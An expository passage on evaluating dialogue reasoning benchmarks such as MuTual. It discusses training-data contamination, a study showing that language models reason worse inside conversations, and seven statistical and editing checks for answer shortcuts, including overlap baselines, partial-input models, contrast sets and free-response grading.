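ChatGPT's 2023 score is weak evidence of how current models perform. On the validation set of ReClor, a similar exam-based test, Xu and colleagues list 58.8% for GPT-3.5, 70.4% for PathReasoner and 84.4% for a January 2024 version of GPT-4. A general model thus overtook the specialized ones on ReClor. The same may well have happened on MuTual, but a ReClor score can't establish that.

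### Could a language model have seen the answers?

MuTual has been public since 2020, so newer language models may have been trained on its items. Such contamination can raise a score without any improvement in reasoning.

Memorization is unlikely to explain the results above. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT could not have memorized MuTual during general pretraining, which they completed before it appeared. ChatGPT's training data could have included the training and development items with their answers. If it did, ChatGPT's 76.2% would be too high, and the trained models' true lead would be larger.

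Contamination would be a more serious problem for a current model that scored, say, 97% on the development set. The model might have reasoned about the dialogues or memorized the correct replies. The test set offers some protection, because entrants submit their rankings to a leaderboard for scoring, and the test answer fields for MuTual-plus are blank in the Hugging Face copy. But Cui and colleagues took the original listening exams from public websites. A model that had memorized an exam question and its correct option could often pick the right reply without having been trained on MuTual.

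Someone could rule out both routes by building new items from exams published after the model's training ended. Rewording the old items would take less work but be less effective, since a model could still recognize the story. Another solution is a benchmark that generates new problems automatically.

### The same problem, alone and in a conversation

Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026), in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, built a benchmark to test whether models reason as well in a conversation as on isolated problems. They include MuTual among the multiple-choice datasets whose results may not carry over to real use.

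Their benchmark, BOULDER, has 100 problems for each of eight travel tasks:

- the total price of a group's train tickets
- the total price of a hotel booking
- the last train that arrives before sunset
- the average time between trains
- which restaurants are open at a given time
- the distance between a hotel and a restaurant
- whether one place is north, south, east or west of another
- the shortest walking route between several places

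In the isolated version, the model receives the data and the question in one prompt. In the dialogue version, it plays a travel assistant partway through a conversation. For example, the user has asked about trains, and the assistant has called a search tool that returned the same data. The user's last message asks the question. The earlier turns come from templates, so both versions have the same correct answer.

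The model writes its own reply, and a second language model extracts the answer. Kartáč and colleagues checked 5,760 of these extractions by hand and corrected the scores for the errors they found. Five tasks require an exact match. For restaurants, the score is the share of listed restaurants that are correct, so leaving one out costs nothing. For distances and train intervals, it is

score = 1 / (1 + error/k)

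where k is 500 meters or five minutes. An error of 500 meters therefore earns 0.5, and no answer earns 0.

The next table gives averages over the eight tasks, calculated from the published scores for each task.

| Model | Alone | In dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Command A 111B | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.98 | 0.71 |
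| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Every model did worse in dialogue, and the overall average fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The paper's text gives Gemini's average in the isolated version as just above 0.70, which doesn't match its task scores. In that version, Gemini often wrote Python code when it should have solved the problem directly.

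Some of the drop occurs because models don't attempt the problem. Distance alone accounts for 27% of the drop, as its average score fell from almost 1.00 to 0.22. Gemini sometimes replied that it couldn't calculate distances, though it did so almost perfectly in the isolated version. Mistral Small answered 1.5 miles for two places about 600 meters apart, which earns a score of about 0.22. It seems to have given a typical distance without using the coordinates.

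Other mistakes are closer to failures of reasoning. In one problem the sun sets at 16:07, and the right answer is a train that leaves at 14:09 and arrives at 15:54. Claude chose this train when given the problem on its own. In dialogue, it chose a train arriving at 12:54 and said the next one, at 13:54, would arrive after sunset. Qwen3 30B told a user that hourly trains ran every half hour, then invented departures to match. Models often gave the answer before explaining it, so the explanation could not help them find the answer.

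To find the cause, Kartáč and colleagues changed one feature of the prompts at a time, or nearly so. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Model | Alone | Alone, with earlier turns added | Full dialogue | Dialogue without tools | Without tools, in a single turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
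| Qwen3 235B | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Kartáč and colleagues conclude that having several turns is the main cause. Adding earlier turns to the isolated problem lowered these five averages by 0.15 to 0.30, which supports their conclusion. However, almost half of Claude's drop comes from the restaurant task, where its score fell from 1.00 to 0.25. Claude scored 0.93 on that task in the full dialogue, so the 0.25 may be due to something peculiar to that prompt.

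Kartáč and colleagues compare the single-turn test with the full dialogue, but the single-turn test also leaves out the tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging the user's messages into one. Compared with the dialogue without tools, merging the messages raised the averages for all five models by between 0.06 and 0.21, which for most of them is a smaller improvement than the comparison with the full dialogue shows.

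The other changes had smaller or less consistent effects. Adding the assistant's role and a request for a friendly tone to the isolated prompt lowered Claude's average from 0.94 to 0.91 and Qwen3 4B's from 0.88 to 0.78. Removing instructions about unrelated travel services helped some models and hurt others. Models also wrote shorter replies in dialogue, even when nothing in the prompt limited their length. Telling models to take more time when a question needed reasoning helped some of them but did not make their replies longer.

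Kartáč and colleagues suggest that models that reason at length before replying could avoid much of the problem, but they consider them too slow and expensive for this kind of assistant. Their results therefore don't show how well such models would perform. BOULDER also relies heavily on calculation, while only about 7% of MuTual's items are algebraic.

The study is relevant to MuTual because a multiple-choice format hides several of these failures. A model choosing among four replies cannot decline to answer, invent a train or ask for information it already has. It is also given the right reply and only needs to rank it above three others. A model could therefore score well on MuTual and still write a poor reply to the same conversation.

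*A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that newer tests of longer conversations also have models write their own replies, which other language models usually grade. Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* tests whether a model keeps following an early instruction, uses details the user mentioned before, revises a text reliably and stays consistent. For each conversation, the grader answers a specific yes-or-no question, such as whether any suggested dessert contains nuts. The grader agreed with people 93% of the time with these questions, but only 36% when it judged from the whole conversation. In spring 2026 the highest scores were 75.5% for Muse Spark and 71.4% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. *MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses records of basketball and ice hockey games to build conversations that average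 33 turns. One question asks which team would be ahead if a player's goals had not counted. A language model grades the replies against a checklist, and the best models in 2025 scored about 70 out of 100. Both tests also depend on memory and on following instructions, so a low score on either does not necessarily mean poor reasoning.

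## How can a researcher check a dialogue benchmark for shortcuts?

Each check detects only certain cues, so no single check can show that a dialogue benchmark is free of shortcuts. The seven checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The first needs only a program that counts words, while the last two need people to rewrite dialogues and judge replies.

### 1. Run word-overlap baselines

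The researcher starts with a program that picks the candidate with the highest lexical overlap with the dialogue, then repeats the test with TF-IDF. Cui and colleagues computed the inverse document frequencies on the training set alone, so the baseline used no information from the test items. The researcher should also test a program that picks the candidate with the lowest overlap, because distractors that copy too much of the dialogue make low overlap a clue to the correct answer.

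A fixed rule can miss a cue that a trained model would detect. The small overlap model that Han and colleagues used to debias BERT would also work as a baseline. Its score would show how well a weighted combination of its four similarity measures predicts the right reply.

If a word-overlap rule scores well above chance, shared words give away some of the answers. A score near chance rules out only the shortcuts that the researcher tested. Content similarity needs a separate baseline, such as ranking the candidates by how close their sentence vectors are to the context's.

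### 2. Compare overlap within each item

Equal averages for right replies and distractors can hide large differences within items. The researcher should therefore compute a margin for every item:

margin = overlap of the right reply − highest overlap of any distractor

The margin is positive when the right reply has the highest overlap and negative when a distractor does. If overlap were unrelated to correctness, about a quarter of the margins would be positive with four candidates, ignoring ties. It helps to repeat the count without small words like "the", because removing them changed the top candidate in MuTual's New York item.

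Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, give a per-item rule that could serve as a model. In multi-hop question answering, a model has to combine facts from several paragraphs. It can skip this work if the words around the answer also occur in the question, because it then only has to find a sentence that resembles the question. The rule has three steps:

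1. Take the five words on each side of the answer in the passage and drop common words. The rest form the set S.
2. Find the words in S that also occur in the question. These form the set O.
3. Flag the item if O has at least two words and |O| / |S| is at least 0.65.

Suppose the question is "In which city was the author of *The Glass Harbor* when she taught music?" and the passage contains "She taught music in Lyon before the war." S is "taught", "music" and "war", and O is "taught" and "music". The ratio is 0.67, so the rule flags the item. A model could find "Lyon" without working out who wrote the book.

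Ho and colleagues applied the rule to questions that require finding one fact to look up another. The rule flagged 151 of 715 questions (21%) in a small version of the HotpotQA dataset and 56 of 5,791 (1%) in 2WikiMultiHopQA. These percentages are rough because they chose the thresholds using only 40 hand-labeled examples.

A version for dialogue could flag an item if the correct reply shares at least two content words with the context and the margin exceeds some threshold. The researcher would also need to hand-label items to set that threshold, preferably more than 40. A flag would show that a shortcut is available, but not that any model uses it.

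### 3. Split accuracy by overlap

To find out whether a model depends on word overlap, a researcher can compare its accuracy on items where overlap favors the right reply (a positive margin) with its accuracy on items where overlap favors a distractor (a negative margin). A hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items might have 600 of the first kind and 400 of the second.

| | Overlap favors right reply (600) | Overlap favors a distractor (400) | All items |
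|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% (540 right) | 45% (180 right) | 72.0% |
| Model B | 73% (438 right) | 71% (284 right) | 72.2% |
| Highest-overlap rule | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

The two models have almost the same total score, but only Model A depends on word overlap. If the benchmark had 400 items of the first kind and 600 of the second, Model A would score 63% and Model B about 72%. Model A's total score therefore depends partly on the mix of items.

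Model A must be doing something besides matching words, since matching alone would score zero on the 400 items. Suppose it follows overlap on a share s of all items and answers the rest with accuracy q, whatever the overlap. Then

s + (1 − s)q = 0.90 and (1 − s)q = 0.45

which gives s = 0.45 and q = 0.82. Other explanations would fit the same two scores, but this one shows that a model can rely heavily on a shortcut and still have real ability.

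Models A and B both beat the highest-overlap rule by about 12 points, so subtracting the rule's score from each model's score doesn't show how they differ. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, explains that this subtraction gives gains minus losses. Model A gains 180 items that the rule gets wrong and loses 60 that the rule gets right, while Model B gains 284 and loses 162.

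A gap between the groups can also appear if the items in which overlap favors the right reply are easier for another reason, such as testing a stated fact. *Auditing Failure Attribution* isolates a cue by moving it while keeping the correct answer the same. In MuTual's New York item, a researcher could replace "It is 11:00 am now in New York" with "Eleven in the morning, then." The reply is still right, but its overlap falls from 0.75 to 0.20. If a model often changes its choice after such edits, it probably relies on word overlap.

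#### How much of a difference is chance?

A test set is a sample of possible items, so a model's score would vary from one test set to another. The standard error of a score p on n items is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of RoBERTa's 71.3% on MuTual's 886 test items is 1.5 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 74%. The Ubuntu test set is much larger. Lowe and colleagues set aside 2% of almost a million conversations for it, which would put the 95% interval within a point of the score.

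Comparing two models on the same items calls for a different calculation, because an easy test set raises both scores. When the scores are close, the standard error of the difference is about √D / n, where D is the number of items that only one model gets right and n is the total number of items.

On MuTual, a two-point difference in accuracy between two models is about 18 items. Whether chance could explain it depends on D, the number of items that only one of the two models answers correctly. If D is 177, a fifth of the test set, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, and chance could easily produce a two-point difference. If D is only 44, the standard error is 0.75 points, and the difference is probably real. A one-point difference, or about nine items, would be convincing only if D were about 21 or less. Cui and colleagues do not report D, so BERT-MC's 1.9-point lead over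 BERT is not good evidence that multi-choice scoring helped.

Splitting the items increases the uncertainty. If MuTual's test set were split into two groups of 443 items, the difference between a model's scores on them would have a 95% margin of about six points. The split could reveal a model like A, but not one that depends only slightly on overlap.

Scores also vary between training runs. Across Han and colleagues' ten training runs, ordinary BERT's scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the ordinary test and 1.7 points on the test with human-written errors. A researcher should therefore train each model several times before interpreting small differences.

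### 4. Train a model on the candidates alone

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, list the steps for a test of this kind:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Remove everything else from the training and test sets.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

MuTual's published candidate-only test skipped the third step and used models trained with the dialogue. If a benchmark has no training set, the researcher can train on half of the test items, as Chandak and colleagues did. In a dataset like MuTual, items from the same conversation should stay in the same half.

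The score of a model that sees only the candidate responses is a lower bound on how well cues in them can predict the answer, since a better model might find more cues. A high score shows that the candidates contain cues, but not that a model that also sees the dialogue relies on them.

A low score from a model that sees only part of the input can mislead too. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding a code word to each premise and each hypothesis in SNLI. When the premise contained A, for example, B in the hypothesis meant "entailment", D meant "neutral" and F meant "contradiction". When the premise contained C, the same three words stood for different labels. A model that saw only one of the sentences could do no better than chance, but a model that saw both could score 100% from the code words without understanding either sentence.

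Word overlap is a relation between the dialogue and a candidate response, so a test that uses only the candidates can't detect it. A benchmark could pass this test and still fail the first check.

Feng and colleagues found a similar problem in the original SNLI data. BERT scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. It correctly predicted "contradiction" from the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the single word "camera", probably because people near cameras in the training data tend to smile.

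A researcher can prompt language models to check individual items for shortcuts. *BenchMarker* has three models choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. It flags an item if they choose correctly but guess the wrong question. Models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA from the options alone, but *BenchMarker* flagged only 6%. Its automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the items they checked.

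The researcher should report both figures for a dialogue benchmark, because guessing the missing conversation, even correctly, is not the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

### 5. Remove, shuffle or swap the context

These tests examine a model trained on complete items. The easiest is to remove the context at test time, but the result is hard to interpret. The model may keep its answer because it never used the context, or it may behave oddly because it has never seen an item without context.

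A researcher can shuffle the turns, which keeps the input closer to normal. But a small drop in performance, like RoBERTa-MC's on MuTual, shows only that the model makes little use of turn order.

Swapping in a context from another item gives the model a familiar kind of input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* uses such swaps as a measurement on tasks that have a label meaning "no relation". The researchers start with items for which the model chose some other label, replace one part of the input with text from a random item, and count how often the model changes its answer, using five random replacements per item. People checked 50 swapped examples from each dataset and found that the answer should have changed in 92% to 100% of them.

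GPT-3 became more accurate but less attentive by this measure when its prompt contained more worked examples, so accuracy is a poor substitute for the test.

A researcher can swap in a different dialogue and keep the same candidate replies. On MuTual-plus, a model that reads the dialogue should then usually choose the safe response, "Could you repeat that?", over the three replies to the original conversation. The new dialogue should end with the same speaker as the old one, or the model might react to the wrong person replying. Ordinary MuTual has no safe response, so the researcher can only count how often the model keeps its original choice, as a model that ignored the dialogue always would.

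However, a swap is a crude change. A model could pass by detecting that the topic is wrong, even if it cannot distinguish a satisfied customer from an unhappy one.

### 6. Edit the dialogue so that another reply is right

A contrast set tests whether a model can make finer distinctions. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, define it as a group of inputs that differ slightly from a test item and usually have a different correct answer. They recommend that the makers of a dataset list the abilities it should test, pick some test items, and edit them by hand to target those abilities. The editors should not look at a model's answers while they work, because the edits might then reflect that model's weaknesses.

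A researcher could edit MuTual's restaurant item so that the woman says everything was awful, Johnny had nowhere to play and she had no time to talk with her sisters. The four replies stay the same, but the apology is now right and the thanks for her compliment is wrong. The thanks still shares the most words with the dialogue, so a program that picks the reply with the most shared words would get the original right and the edited version wrong. Because the overlap ranking does not change, the edit does not create a new word cue.

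Gardner and colleagues also measure consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every version right, including the original. These are some of their results for strong models of the time. The first two DROP figures include partial credit for partly correct answers.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
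| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic from a passage | 79.9% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two images? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

The edits lowered the models' scores more than the researchers' own. On four datasets, the researchers answered items that others had edited and scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower than on the originals, while the models scored between 4.6 and 15.2 points lower.

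Consistency, the share of examples for which a model gets every version right, needs more careful interpretation because it falls as the number of versions grows. On IMDb, the model's accuracies on the two versions were 93.8% and 84.2%. If its errors on them were unrelated, it would get both right 0.938 × 0.842 = 79.0% of the time, close to the actual 77.8%. The low consistency on IMDb therefore adds little information beyond the drop in accuracy.

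A researcher can pair the same candidate answers with two versions of a dialogue that require different answers. A model that ignores the dialogue gives the same answer both times, so it never gets both versions right. *Same Words, Different Actions* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to test how Chinese voice assistants decide whether to stop talking when a user speaks over them. "Oh right, gotta buy soy sauce" may be a passing comment if the assistant is already listing groceries, but a new request if the user has just said that they need nothing else.

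The Easy Turn system correctly stopped for 98.9% of real interruptions, but it also stopped for almost all passing comments and got none of the 100 pairs of interruptions and comments completely right. This is unsurprising, since it received only the user's remark, not the conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the conversation as text, got 79% of the pairs right.

The recordings in each pair were not identical, and the interruptions began with added emphasis. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that judging a pair correctly does not prove that the system used the conversation. Written dialogue avoids this problem, but an edit can introduce other differences, such as a longer final turn.

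Most of Gardner and colleagues' edits took one to three minutes each. At that rate, editing 200 MuTual items would take three to ten hours, though checking each edit against four replies might take longer. Failure on the edited items would show that a model lacks an ability, but success would not prove the opposite, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

### 7. Ask people whether the distractors are wrong

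If a distractor is acceptable, a model may lose points for a good answer. People who did not write the items should check each candidate in its context, without knowing which one the dataset marks as right. Han and colleagues counted a line found by their search system as acceptable only if all three judges considered it sensible.

A small check can miss distractors that are acceptable responses. If people examine 200 randomly chosen distractors and accept none, the true rate of acceptable distractors could still be as high as about 1.5% (3/200, a standard approximation for a 95% limit). With three distractors per item, more than 4% of items could be affected.

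The check for questions with more than one correct answer belongs at the end because a researcher who finds a shortcut will often rewrite distractors, and the new ones may be worse. *BenchMarker* examined MMLU-Pro, whose makers used a language model to add distractors to an earlier benchmark. It estimated that the share of questions with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about a change in atomic number, the right answer was "zero" and a new distractor was "does not change".

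Asking a language model to repair the items did not solve the problem either. When three models rewrote flawed TruthfulQA questions, between 56% and 68% of the rewritten questions had a new error, according to *BenchMarker*'s automatic judges. A researcher therefore needs to repeat the earlier checks after any rewriting.

People can't replace those checks. They read one item at a time, whereas many shortcuts are patterns across thousands of items.

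### Dropping the candidates altogether

A model cannot exploit shortcuts in the candidate answers if the benchmark doesn't provide any. Chandak and colleagues show a model only the question, let it write an answer, and have a second model decide whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. They tested the method on mathematics problems, where a program could check which answers were correct. The table shows how well each method agreed with that program, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

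| Grading method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 grades without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares with a reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 compares with a reference answer | 0.98 |

Most errors in multiple choice came from models that picked the right option but could not produce the answer themselves. Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than solving the problem, which explains why a very small model compared them so well.

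When recent models graded answers given in words, they agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. Models scored more than 20 points lower on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when they weren't given options, and some models changed places in the ranking. Grading added little expense because models wrote shorter answers when they had no options to consider.

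The main drawback was that Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the questions, because many made sense only with their options or had several correct answers. Losing half of MuTual's test items would widen the 95% margin of error on a score of 71% from three points to more than four. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving vague answers or several answers at once.

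All of this is harder in open conversation. The restaurant owner could thank the woman, invite her family back or offer to pass her praise on to the cook. Only the first matches MuTual's reference reply, so a strict grader would reject the other two, which are also good. Writing more references would help, but nobody could list every suitable reply.

Each MuTual item began as an exam question with a definite answer, such as how the speakers are related. A researcher could ask the model that question directly, without showing it answer options that might contain shortcuts, and compare its answer with the exam's. This would test the inference, but not whether the model can use it in conversation.

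A researcher could also let the model write the next line and have a grader answer a specific question about it, as MultiChallenge does. For the restaurant item, the question might be whether the reply suits a restaurant owner speaking to a happy customer. The researcher would have to write such a question for every item and check the grader against human judgments. Even then, a reply like "That's lovely to hear" would suit the conversation without showing whether the model had worked out who was speaking.
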